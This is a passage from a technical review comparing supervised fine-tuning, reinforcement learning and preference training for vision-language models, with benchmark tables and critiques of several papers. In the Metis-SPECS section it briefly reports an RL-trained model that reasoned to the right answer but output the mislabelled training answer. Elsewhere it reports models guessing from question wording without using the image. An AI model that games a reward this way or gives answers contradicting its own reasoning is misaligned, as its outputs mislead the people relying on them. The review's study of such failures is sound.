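| Model merging | 54.3 | 66.2 | 53.7 | 71.8 | 50.4 | 29.6 |

None of the five beat RL alone on average, and the two-stage recipe did no better than SFT alone. All versions used the same questions but different amounts of computation. The two-stage model went through both stages of training, so too little training can't explain its low score. On MathVision, the hardest of the five benchmarks, all the trained versions score within a point of each other, so the ranking comes from the other four.

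The team also sorted the benchmark questions into five levels by how often the original model solved them in 16 tries, from at least 12 successes at the easiest level to fewer than two at the hardest. RL raised accuracy at every level. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest questions but raised it on harder ones, and it beat RL at the hardest one or two levels. The SFT model's answers were more than ten times as long as the original's, and the team attributes its lower accuracy on easy questions to overthinking.

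Sorting the questions by difficulty exaggerates this pattern. A model has little room to improve on questions it already solves most of the time, and little room to get worse on questions it almost never solves, so training that only changes which questions it gets right will seem to hurt on easy questions and help on hard ones. This doesn't explain SFT's lead over RL on the hardest questions, because the same sorting applies to both.

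With data mixing, the average answer on MMStar grew from the RL model's 187 tokens to 1,999, even though long traces made up only about 5% of the training examples. Answers grew much less on the other four benchmarks. The increase on MMStar could come from a few endless loops rather than longer reasoning in general, since one answer in 13 running to the 24,000-token limit would be enough to produce the new average.

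### Why the stages did not add up

On the same model, Wei's and Yu's teams found the two-stage recipe slightly better than GRPO alone, and Vision-R1 gained 3.6 points from its cold start. Here, however, the two-stage model scored 3.7 points lower than GRPO alone.

The traces are one likely reason. A model the same size as the student wrote them, so the student could learn R1's long-winded style from them but not much new mathematics. SFT on the 1,000 text problems had produced a higher average score (52.5) than SFT on the 34,000 image traces (51.4), but the team didn't try RL starting from the text-trained model.

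The RL settings may also have suited the original model better than the fine-tuned one. The team kept the KL term, which penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, because dropping it lowered the score of RL alone from 55.1 to 52.9. After a cold start, the reference copy is normally the fine-tuned model, so the KL term discourages changes to the behaviour learned in fine-tuning. For this reason, Wang and colleagues removed the term from the stage they added after SFT.

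Vision-R1 recovered from its cold start only when its developers limited answers to 4,000 tokens. When the Huawei team tried that limit after SFT, a fifth of the answers soon ran over it and training crashed. The team used a 16,000-token limit instead, but Vision-R1's model hadn't recovered at that limit either. At the 4,000-token limit, Vision-R1 sampled 16 rollouts per question and the Huawei team sampled eight. Vision-R1's groups were therefore more likely to contain a finished answer, but nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

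Cutting the SFT from four passes to one didn't help. In other training setups, a short cold start can be a disadvantage. Bousselham and colleagues saved checkpoints after 500 to 4,000 steps of SFT on a teacher's traces, then trained each with the same RL, using feedback from that teacher. Only the later checkpoints benefited from the feedback, and they improved substantially.

In the Huawei team's RL runs, removing the questions that the original model solved in all eight rollouts lowered the final average from 55.1 to 52.8. The advantages for these questions are zero, but the team argues that they still affect training through the KL term, which keeps the model's answers to easy questions stable. DAPO has no KL term, so it loses nothing by filtering them out.

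### Adding the correct answer to the rollouts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ViSurf*, merge the stages more tightly. For each question, they add the known correct answer to the group of rollouts and compute advantages across the whole group. Suppose eight rollouts fail and get a reward of 0, while the added answer gets 1. The mean reward is 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.31, so the added answer has an advantage of +2.83 and each failure −0.35. In ordinary GRPO, the eight failures would each have an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

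The imitation should fade as the model improves. When a rollout scores at least as well as the added answer, the method gives the added answer the same reward as the best rollout. The paper states that the added answer's advantage then becomes zero, but under the paper's formula this happens only when every rollout has the same reward. If one of eight rollouts succeeded, the advantage would still be +1.87.

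Liu and colleagues report that this single stage beats SFT, RL and the two-stage recipe on tasks ranging from outlining objects to locating skin lesions. Unlike the Huawei team's traces, the added answers contain no reasoning, so the model can't pick up a teacher's wordy style from them.

The paper's case for needing both methods is weaker than it looks. When asked to outline something that wasn't in the picture, the RL model always outlined something anyway. The paper says that SFT, by contrast, tends to learn to recognise when an object is missing. But the SFT model did so only 3.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the original model, so SFT had barely taught this either.

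### A cold start that teaches layout

An SFT cold start teaches the answer, the reasoning and the output format at once. In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the format first and leave the reasoning to RL. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *SPECS*.

The team first trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, only to produce data. It then builds 9,155 pairs of answers that are all correct. The preferred answer in each pair comes from the RL-trained model and has the required layout. The rejected one has a faulty layout, if necessary because the team has deleted or moved some of the tags that mark the reasoning and the answer. The original model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

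$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer to input $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference between the two ratios affects the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

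The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. This happened when the team used DPO alone, so they added the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, with equal weight. Finally, they trained the model with GRPO on the same questions used to train the RL model that supplied the data.

### The generalisation factor

To compare cold starts before RL, the team defines a generalisation factor:

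$$\Gamma=\frac{(1+b^2)\,G_{\text{ID}}\,G_{\text{OOD}}}{b^2\,G_{\text{ID}}+G_{\text{OOD}}}$$

$G_{\text{ID}}$ and $G_{\text{OOD}}$ are the model's gains over the original on in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, with scores scaled between 0 and 1. Setting $b=2$ gives the out-of-distribution gain more weight.

Suppose one cold start gains 0.40 in-distribution and 0.10 out-of-distribution. Its factor is $5\times0.40\times0.10/(4\times0.40+0.10)$, or about 0.12. A second cold start that gains 0.25 on both has a factor of 0.25. Both have the same average gain, but the second has a higher factor because it generalises better.

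The formula works only if both gains are positive. A model that gains 0.1 in-distribution and loses 0.5 out-of-distribution gets a factor of +2.5, which is higher than any model with two positive gains can reach.

The out-of-distribution test is also very narrow. The training prompt specifies tags named "think" and "answer", and the test prompt specifies "cot" and "response". Models trained with SFT learned the familiar layout fastest but did poorly with the new names. DPO did better with them, and DPO combined with the SFT loss had the highest factor. This resembles Chu's card game, where SFT on a fixed rule taught models to ignore the prompt. The team reports that cold starts with a higher factor scored better after RL, but it compared only three.

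### Preference training against SFT

The table gives averages over five benchmarks: MEGA-Bench, MMMU, MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse. The direct GRPO row averages the scores that *Metis-SPECS* lists for the RL model that supplied the data.

| Cold start | Before final GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | – | 47.7 |
| Preference pairs, answers by Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.9 | 46.4 |
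| Preference pairs, answers by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| Preference pairs, answers by the original model | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Preference pairs, answers by the RL model | 47.3 | 50.0 |

The SFT cold start led to about the same final score as direct RL, while a cold start with preference training (DPO) led to a score more than two points higher. Both cold starts used the same preferred answers and 140 training steps. DPO needed about twice as much computation because it processes two answers per question, but this added only eight minutes.

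The comparison with direct RL is less fair because the full recipe runs GRPO twice, once to produce the data and once at the end. Direct RL might have closed the gap if it had run for twice as long. The headline gain of 12.2 points on MathVista also starts from a score of 63.7 for the original model, while most other projects measured the same model at between 66 and 69.

The pairs may teach more than layout. The preferred answers come from a model already improved by RL, and they use somewhat more words that mark reasoning steps. Preference training on these answers brought the original model to 47.3, close to the RL model's 47.9. When the preferred answers came from the original model itself, it reached only 45.1. The source of the answers should have made less difference if only layout mattered.

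The team also tried pairs in which the rejected answer could be wrong as well as badly laid out. This version scored slightly higher than the layout-only version before RL, at 47.7, but lower after it, at 48.7. The result is only weak evidence for teaching layout alone, because this version's MMMU and MathVerse scores are identical to two decimal places before and after 400 steps of RL, which looks like a copying error.

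Checking the preferred answers mattered nearly as much as choosing DPO over SFT. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove answers whose reasoning contradicted their conclusion raised the final average from 48.1 to 50.0. In one such answer, the RL model correctly reasoned that the answer was 4 but then gave 3, the incorrect label in the training data. It had apparently learned to produce the expected answer regardless of its reasoning.

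### Reinforcement learning first

In *Metis-RISE*, Qiu, Lan and colleagues (2025) put RL before SFT because they had found that early SFT restricts what a model explores during RL. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with a version of DAPO on about 40,000 questions, then had each model attempt a pool of questions several times. If a model solved a question only sometimes, they used one of its correct answers as an SFT example. If it never solved the question, they used a solution written by a stronger model. This gave about 15,000 examples.

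Some correct answers to closed questions were lucky guesses after faulty reasoning, so the team left out all true-or-false questions and any multiple-choice question that the model got right less than half the time.

| Stage | 7B, average of six benchmarks | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| After RL | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| After RL, then SFT | 46.4 | 56.6 |

The 7B model scored 45.7 after SFT on image questions alone and 45.5 after SFT on text questions alone, so most of the gain didn't depend on mixing the two. The model gained 4.2 points on MathVerse and none on MathVision.

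SFT before RL often lowered the scores of Qwen models, but here SFT after RL raised them. Many of the SFT examples were the model's own answers, so imitating them would change the model less. The others covered questions on which the model had earned no reward during RL. Qiu and colleagues didn't train separate versions on the two kinds of example, so either could explain the gain.

They also didn't test putting the same 15,000 examples before RL, or using the extra computation for more RL. Their results show that SFT can help after RL, but not that this order is better. The six benchmarks cover only mathematics and logic, so they can't show whether the last stage weakened any of the model's general skills.

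*What Broke & Why* points out that DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT used the RL model's best outputs. Metis-RISE does much the same, but without the first cold start.

### A base model without instruction tuning

"Direct RL" usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, which has already had a lot of SFT from its developer. In March 2025, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, removed that stage too. They applied GRPO to the base version of Qwen2-VL-2B, using synthetic questions about counting, depth and the positions of objects, and called the result VisualThinker-R1-Zero. These are its scores on CVBench:

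| Model | Total | Counting | Relations | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.4 | 54.7 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 31.7 |
| Base, then SFT | 57.8 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 55.0 | 45.8 |
| Base, then GRPO | 59.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 55.6 | 45.4 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, then GRPO | 66.0 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |

The gain of 28 points over the base model comes mostly from learning to give an answer at all. Depth questions offer two options, so guessing would score about 50%, yet the base model scored 0.2%. Early in training it tended to write HTML code. After GRPO it scored 54.2% on depth, only a little better than guessing. RL could fix the format because the model already answered more than half of the counting questions correctly, which gave RL correct answers to reward. The untrained model in *EmbodyAgent* had no such base of correct answers.

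GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than SFT. Both used the same dataset, but the paper doesn't state whether they used the same amount of compute. The paper also gives two scores, 66.0 and 63.6, for what seems to be the same GRPO run on the instruction-tuned model. If repeated runs differ that much, a 1.6-point lead is weak evidence that GRPO is better.

The team describes its work on the instruction-tuned model as a failure because it did not reproduce the long, self-questioning reasoning of R1-Zero, although this model reached the highest accuracy. During RL, the base model's answers grew longer and began to include lines like "But wait! I can think of something else", while the instruction-tuned model's answers became shorter. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the instruction-tuned model wrote that it would measure the distance to each and then simply answered "box".

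The team suspects that RL raised this model's score without teaching it to reason, but the questions may not need much reasoning. A person can see which of two objects is closer without writing anything down, and the text before the answer earns no reward. An instruction-tuned model can already give a short, readable answer, so RL puts little pressure on it to write a longer one.

Rewarding longer answers didn't help either. When the team added 0.001 to the reward for every extra token, the model kept listing where the giraffe in a picture was not, until it reached the length limit. Its answers became much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

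### Separate stages for perception and reasoning

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, divided the training by skill. Their main recipe uses RL throughout, first on perception, then on text-only mathematics, and finally on visual reasoning. For the perception stage, they had a language model write questions from detailed image captions. They kept the questions that Qwen models answered correctly from the caption but wrongly from the image, which suggests that the models had trouble perceiving the image.

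For comparison, they trained on a shuffled mixture of the same three datasets for the same total of 930 steps. They also changed the order of the stages, and in one version replaced the RL on perception with SFT on captions. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics and four perception benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 62.2 |
| All data mixed | 58.3 | 64.7 |
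| Perception, text, visual reasoning | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Text, perception, visual reasoning | 59.6 | 65.8 |
| Visual reasoning, text, perception | 55.9 | 64.8 |
| SFT on captions, text, visual reasoning | 56.4 | 65.1 |

Separate stages beat the mixture by a little over one point. The advantage remained when both methods treated the visual encoder the same way, and it also appeared on two InternVL models. Over three repeated runs, the staged Qwen3 model scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks, which makes the small difference more credible than most differences of its size. *Youtu-VL* (2026) uses a similar order, with RL on perception, then reasoning, then general questions, but doesn't compare it with any other order.

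Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn perception before visual reasoning. As evidence that perception is the bottleneck, they report that a judge model, which agreed with people on 33 of 40 checks, traced 87% of Qwen3's wrong answers to misread images. But training the skills in separate stages led to only slightly fewer such errors than training on a mixture (781 versus 805 in 3,044 answers). Ordering the mixed questions from easy to hard improved scores about as much as separating the skills, though on a slightly different set of tests, and doing both improved them more than either alone.

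The reversed order doesn't fully fit the explanation. Its training ended with perception, yet on Qwen2.5 it had the lowest perception average of the three orders. Most of that model's overall loss in score came from two of the eight benchmarks, and its MathVision score was the highest of the three orders.

The version with SFT is most relevant to the cold start. After SFT on captions and two stages of RL, Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower than it had before training. On the stronger Qwen3, the same substitution lowered the score by only 0.6 points. These two results suggest that SFT does less harm to stronger models, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. However, the substitution changed the task as well as the method, because the SFT version learned to write captions while the other learned to answer difficult questions. A fairer test would run SFT on the answers to the same questions.

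### Filtering traces for faithfulness

Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Be Faithful When Response*, keep the usual order but change the traces used in the cold start. They argue that a model that interprets images poorly will learn shortcuts during RL, because guessing from the wording of a question also earns rewards. They therefore begin with SFT on traces that depend on the image.

They divide each correct trace into short units, such as an observation from the image or a step of inference. They then remove one unit at a time and have a model answer again from what remains. They keep a trace if at least one removal makes the answer wrong and a judge model gives the trace full marks for its use of the image, its logic and its consistency. This left 60,000 of about 122,000 traces.

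The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B on five benchmarks of diagrams, charts and science questions. RL used another 20,000 questions.

| Cold start | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| 20,000 traces | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| 40,000 traces | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| 60,000 traces | 78.9 | 79.4 |

The cold start accounts for nearly all of the gain. RL added only 0.2 points without it and about half a point with it. The models with a cold start were also trained on up to 60,000 more examples. The benchmarks come from the same collections as the training questions, so the results are in-distribution.

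The evidence about shortcuts is indirect. Without a cold start, the RL reward rose slowly and levelled off early, whereas with one it stayed low at first and then climbed steeply to a higher level. Both curves fit the team's explanation, but they would look much the same if the cold start had simply taught the model to answer this kind of question. The team didn't measure how often either model ignored the image after RL.

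The filter may also tend to select for harder questions, not just faithful traces. If a model can answer a question easily from the image alone, removing part of the trace won't change its answer, so the trace fails the test however accurate it is. Gao and colleagues didn't train a version on unfiltered traces. SFT on 20,000 correct traces picked at random, followed by the same RL, would show whether the filter contributed anything.

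## What each stage changes inside the model

A vision-language model can score higher on a visual benchmark because it reads images better, reasons better from the same reading, or guesses better. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tried to separate these causes. They compared models before training, after the cold start and after reinforcement learning (RL), then built hybrids from the layers of different checkpoints, so they call the method a "Frankenstein-style" analysis. It requires a checkpoint from every stage, which most projects don't release. They used three projects that do: OpenMMReasoner, ReVisual-R1 and MMR1, another project that follows SFT with GRPO. All three started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

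### Vision, alignment and reasoning

The team measured three abilities:

- **Vision:** general questions about images from MathVista. An answer counts only if the model is right with the image and wrong when a black image of the same size replaces it.
- **Vision-to-reasoning alignment:** mathematics questions from MathVista. The model has to be right twice, once with the image and once with a black image and a written description of the original.
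- **Reasoning:** text-only problems from MATH-500.

Let $c_n$ be 1 if the model answers question $n$ correctly with the input in brackets, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ questions, the first two measures are then

$$\text{Vision}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}c_n(\text{image})\,\big(1-c_n(\text{black})\big)$$

$$\text{Alignment}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}c_n(\text{image})\;c_n(\text{black + description})$$ The black image in the vision measure removes questions that the model can answer from the wording alone.

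These are the scores for the original model, after the cold start and after RL:

| Family | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

The average over four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage in all three families, but the vision and reasoning scores did not. RL lowered the vision score in two families and raised it in the third. The reasoning score improved at both stages only in ReVisual-R1. In Li and colleagues' results, alignment never fell and RL raised it in every family, although they write that it doesn't improve steadily.

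The vision score can fall even if the model sees as well as before. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 13 of those 60 correctly with a black image too. Its score is 47. If RL makes it better at guessing, so that it gets 18 of the 60 right with a black image, the score drops to 42, the same drop as in OpenMMReasoner. Ruling this out would require separate accuracies for the real and black images. The alignment measure can rise even if the model sees no better, because a model that improves at mathematics will pass both halves of the test more often.

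The flat reasoning score in OpenMMReasoner also depends on the choice of test. In Zhang's own tests, RL raised the same model's score by about ten points on AIME 2024, a much harder test.

### How many questions the scores rest on

Li and colleagues don't state $N$, the number of questions, but they probably used 100 for each ability. Their scores for the three abilities are all whole numbers, although the benchmark scores in the same paper have decimals. If they had used all 500 problems in MATH-500, the scores would come in steps of 0.2 and most would not be whole.

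One question is then worth one point. If two checkpoints differ on 20 of the 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points, so the gap has to reach about nine points to be distinguishable from chance. The fall in vision from 47 to 42 is well below that. RL's gains in alignment are also too small individually, though the largest, eight points in MMR1, only just falls short. But alignment rose in all three families, and the average gain of 5.7 points is a little over twice its standard error. This treats the families as independent, which is generous because they answered the same questions. Better alignment is still the most credible effect of RL in these scores.

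### Attention to the image

The team next measured how much attention the model pays to the image while it writes its reasoning. For layer $\ell$ of the language model, they average the attention $A_{ij}$ from each reasoning token $i$ to each visual token $j$:

$$a_\ell=\frac{1}{HRV}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{V}A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

Here $R$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $V$ the number of visual tokens and $H$ the number of attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. The visual attention score from Luo's team instead measures attention from the question tokens. In all three families, attention to the image in the middle and later layers was higher after RL than after the cold start. In the early layers it was about the same.

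The increase in attention to the image is consistent, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model reads the image better. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, and later tokens in a long answer spread them over more earlier text. If RL made the answers shorter, the image's share could rise for that reason alone. Comparing tokens at the same position in the answer would show whether answer length explains the increase.

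### What the layers do and how their weights change

To find out what different layers do, Li and colleagues ran two tests on the original 7B model, whose language model has 28 layers. To test vision, they made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the word shown, the number of objects or an object's position. They then replaced one picture's visual tokens with the other's at a single layer and counted how often the answer changed. To test reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how many more text-only mathematics problems the model got wrong.

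Recognising an object depended mainly on the first third of the layers. Reading text, counting and locating objects also involved the middle third, and mathematics relied most on the last third. The team therefore divided the model into ten early, nine middle and nine late layers, and describes the borders as approximate.

They then subtracted the original weights of each layer from the trained ones:

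$$\Delta W^{(\ell)}=W^{(\ell)}_{\text{trained}}-W^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}}$$

The size of the change is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its singular values show whether the change is spread over many independent directions or lies mostly in a few. Both stages changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, the changes after RL lay in fewer directions than those after the cold start.

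That difference is hard to interpret. The paper uses "base" for the original model, and under that definition the RL model's $\Delta W$ also includes the cold start's changes. A large change in weights may also have little effect on the answers, so this comparison can suggest where to look but not what RL improved. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) gives slight support for looking at the middle layers. Its preliminary probe compared versions of a video model trained with different reward strengths and found the largest differences in those layers and hardly any in the final ones. However, the middle-layer differences were within the range of chance.

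### Hybrids of two checkpoints

For a more direct test, the team copied layers from the RL model into the cold-start model without any further training. If RL stores an improvement in certain layers, the hybrid should gain it too. These are the gains over the cold-start model, recalculated from the scores because the paper prints two of them wrongly:

| Layers from the RL model | Alignment: OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 | Reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
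|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4 | +5 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Early and middle | +8 | +4 | +2 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and late | 0 | +11 | −5 | −5 | +12 | +7 |
| Early | +2 | +10 | 0 | −5 | +19 | +4 |
| Middle | +3 | +6 | +4 | +2 | −4 | +5 |
| Late | +3 | +4 | +2 | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| All | +6 | +8 | +3 | 0 | +2 | +7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the hybrid in the first row, which takes its early layers from the cold-start model and the rest from the RL model. It is the only hybrid that improved both abilities in every family, and they conclude that RL's useful changes are in the middle and late layers.

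However, the hybrid in the second row does nearly as well, and its late layers come from the cold start. It misses the same standard by one correct answer, only because OpenMMReasoner's reasoning score stayed at 78, which was also the full RL model's score. On average, the second hybrid gained slightly more in alignment and slightly less in reasoning than the first, and it kept the cold start's vision score, while the first lost about three points.

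The evidence is stronger for the middle layers than for the late ones, since all three hybrids with the RL model's middle layers improved alignment in every family. But copying only the late layers also improved alignment in every family, and the gains in the table are too small, on about 100 questions, for a reliable ranking.

Merging models can produce strange results. Replacing the early layers of MMR1's cold-start model with those of its RL model raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, although the full RL model scored only 62. This 19-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Whatever caused it, RL can't have stored that much better reasoning in the early layers, because the full RL model contains the same layers and gained only two points.

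### Freezing layers during reinforcement learning

A successful transplant shows that a change can be useful, but not that it is necessary for RL. The team therefore repeated RL with one third of the layers frozen at their cold-start values. This experiment used a smaller model. The model card for AIcell's *Frankenstein-IN*, the cold-start checkpoint the team released, lists Qwen2.5-VL-3B as its starting point. The last column averages the paper's scores on MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse.

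| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | Three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0 |
| RL on all layers | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that changes in the middle and late layers are necessary, and that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements" in both the separate abilities and the benchmarks. The table doesn't support this. With the late layers frozen, alignment still rose from 21 to 27, three-quarters of the gain from full RL, and reasoning reached 34, the same as with full RL. With the middle layers frozen, alignment was no lower than with full RL, and reasoning was four points higher. On the benchmarks, full RL scored slightly below the cold start on average, so there was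 no average improvement for freezing to eliminate.

The results support the weaker claim that RL can produce its gains without changing the early layers. The middle and late layers may be able to substitute for each other, in which case freezing only one of them would do little harm. Freezing both would test whether RL needs to change at least one of them, but the team didn't try it.

The RL run in this experiment was also very small. It ran for 2,000 steps on two processors, with one question per processor and four rollouts per question, so it covered at most about 4,000 questions. Answers could not exceed 2,048 tokens, so some of the gain in reasoning may come from learning to finish within that limit.

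### Card recognition and the visual encoder

Chu and colleagues' model got better at recognising playing cards during RL and worse during SFT, which seems to conflict with the view that RL mostly improves alignment and reasoning.

But Chu's team subtracted 1.5 points from the reward whenever the model misread the cards or, in the navigation task, missed a landmark, whereas the usual reward in visual mathematics scores only the final answer and the format. They also trained every part of the model, so the improvement could lie in the visual encoder, the language model or both.

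Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, examined the encoder alone. They trained models on the same 20,000 questions with either SFT or DPO (training on preference pairs), which they count as a form of RL. They then detached the encoder, froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the object in a photograph. Higher classifier accuracy means that the encoder provides more usable information.

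For one model, the classifier was right on 50.5% of ImageNet photographs after DPO and on 48.5% after SFT. The team repeated the comparison with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, training for 1,500 steps with each method:

| Test | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object (encoder only) | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| Labelling the parts of a scene (encoder only) | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Reading text and charts (whole model) | 69.0 | 73.3 |
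| Vision-centred questions (whole model) | 58.0 | 61.4 |
| Knowledge questions (whole model) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The results are consistent, but they don't include the model before this training. The gap could have arisen because RL improved the encoder, or because SFT damaged it while RL left it unchanged. The experiments support the claim in the paper's title, which is only that RL is better than SFT.

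In another experiment, Song and colleagues did include the original encoders. They joined one of them, SigLIP2, to a fresh language model and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks. The original encoder scored 52.4. They also tested two versions that had first gone through supervised training on about three million examples. The one that finished with SFT scored 54.6, and the one that finished with DPO scored 55.6. Choosing DPO rather than SFT for the last step therefore explains only one of the 3.2 points gained over the original.

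The comparison with SFT may also favour DPO, because the dataset was made for preference training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO's lead over SFT on the benchmarks shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8 when the team kept only examples whose preferred answer was under 30 words.

The three teams' findings don't conflict, because each team measured something different against a different baseline. Li's team counted the questions where the image turned a wrong answer into a right one, before and after RL. Chu's team measured whether the model could name cards, and tracked RL and SFT from a shared starting point. Song's team measured what a classifier could extract from the encoder, and compared RL only with SFT. An encoder could easily improve by two points on Song's test without visibly changing the results on Li's 100 questions.

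The rewards also differed. Song's team used GRPO code that trains models to draw boxes around objects, so its reward, like Chu's, depends directly on visual perception. The three families in Li's analysis learned mostly from questions where an algebra mistake can lose the reward as easily as a misread diagram.

### When the reward requires looking

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL models with no cold start and a frozen visual encoder. They trained some models on geometry questions with their diagrams and others on the same questions with a grey rectangle in place of each diagram, then tested all the models with the real diagrams.

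The 3B model improved by 23.8 points when trained with diagrams and by 12.5 points when trained with grey rectangles. The 7B model achieved nearly four-fifths of its full gain when trained without diagrams. Much of the apparent improvement in visual reasoning can therefore come from training without diagrams.

Ye and colleagues also asked the 3B model for the coordinates of a named point in a plot. They used 600 pairs of plots with the same question but different answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right, so it couldn't score by ignoring the picture. Geometry training with diagrams hardly changed this score. In two longer runs of 400 steps, with the encoder now trainable, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while the plot score fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

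The team then designed questions that a model can't answer without searching the picture, for example "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The prompt doesn't name the point, and the plots come in pairs whose answers either match or differ. After 100 steps on plots with 8 or 12 points, the 7B model's accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. A model trained on grey rectangles instead of plots gained almost nothing. When the team added captions that gave away the answers to the training questions, the gain shrank by nearly two-thirds.

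So RL can improve perception if the reward depends on it. Because the encoder was frozen, the whole improvement came from how the language model uses the visual tokens. A test of the encoder alone, such as Song's classifier, would have shown no change, so it can't determine whether a model's perception has improved.

Ordinary benchmarks seem to offer less of this incentive. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many of a model's errors come from perception by giving the model a stronger model's description of the image and counting how many wrong answers it then corrected. To estimate reasoning errors, the study gave the weaker model's description to the stronger model. Across 17 benchmarks, RL tended to bring smaller gains where better descriptions fixed more errors, and larger gains where better reasoning fixed more.

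Yang and colleagues argue that perception improves less because the reward affects attention to the image only through the model's output. But the reward affects every other computation inside the model in the same way, including reasoning, so this can't by itself explain the difference.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation and tests it on both stages. The models copy a Sudoku grid or a graph from an image into text and then solve the puzzle. The researchers scored the copy separately, and measured reasoning by giving the model a perfect copy. Both SFT and the RL that followed improved reasoning more than copying.

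In SFT, the copy made up only about 2% of the tokens, so it had little influence on the loss. In RL, the reward's correlation was at least 0.65 with correct reasoning but at most 0.43 with a correct copy, because even a perfect copy gets no reward if the solution is wrong.

The team then gave perception more weight in each stage. On the graph puzzles, weighting the copy more heavily in SFT raised Qwen3-VL-2B's success rate from 9.8% to 21.0%. Adding a reward for correct copying in RL raised it from 18.8% to 22.4%. Across both puzzles and both models in the study, reweighting SFT added 10 to 14 points, while the extra reward changed the success rate by between −1.6 and +6.0 points. The two stages started from different checkpoints, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but changing the cold start may improve perception more than changing the reward.

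## Explanations for the difference in generalisation

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why reinforcement learning (RL) often generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL may skip the examples that do harm, stay closer to the original model, put less weight on surprising tokens, or only strengthen solutions the model could already produce. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice about the cold start.

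### Skipping the hardest examples

Lu and Feng attribute much of RL's advantage on unfamiliar images to its focus on questions of medium difficulty, since GRPO gets no signal from questions the model always or never solves. If they are right, SFT on the medium questions alone should generalise about as well as RL.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B on two tasks: naming the object in a photograph, and drawing a box around an object described in words. Each model had a short round of SFT on 400 examples, then answered each of about 10,000 training questions eight times. A question counted as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. Lu and Feng then ran SFT on equally large samples of each kind. These are the 7B model's scores for naming objects:

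| SFT data | Ordinary photographs | Artistic pictures (ImageNet-R) | Misleading photographs (ImageNet-A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first 400 examples | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
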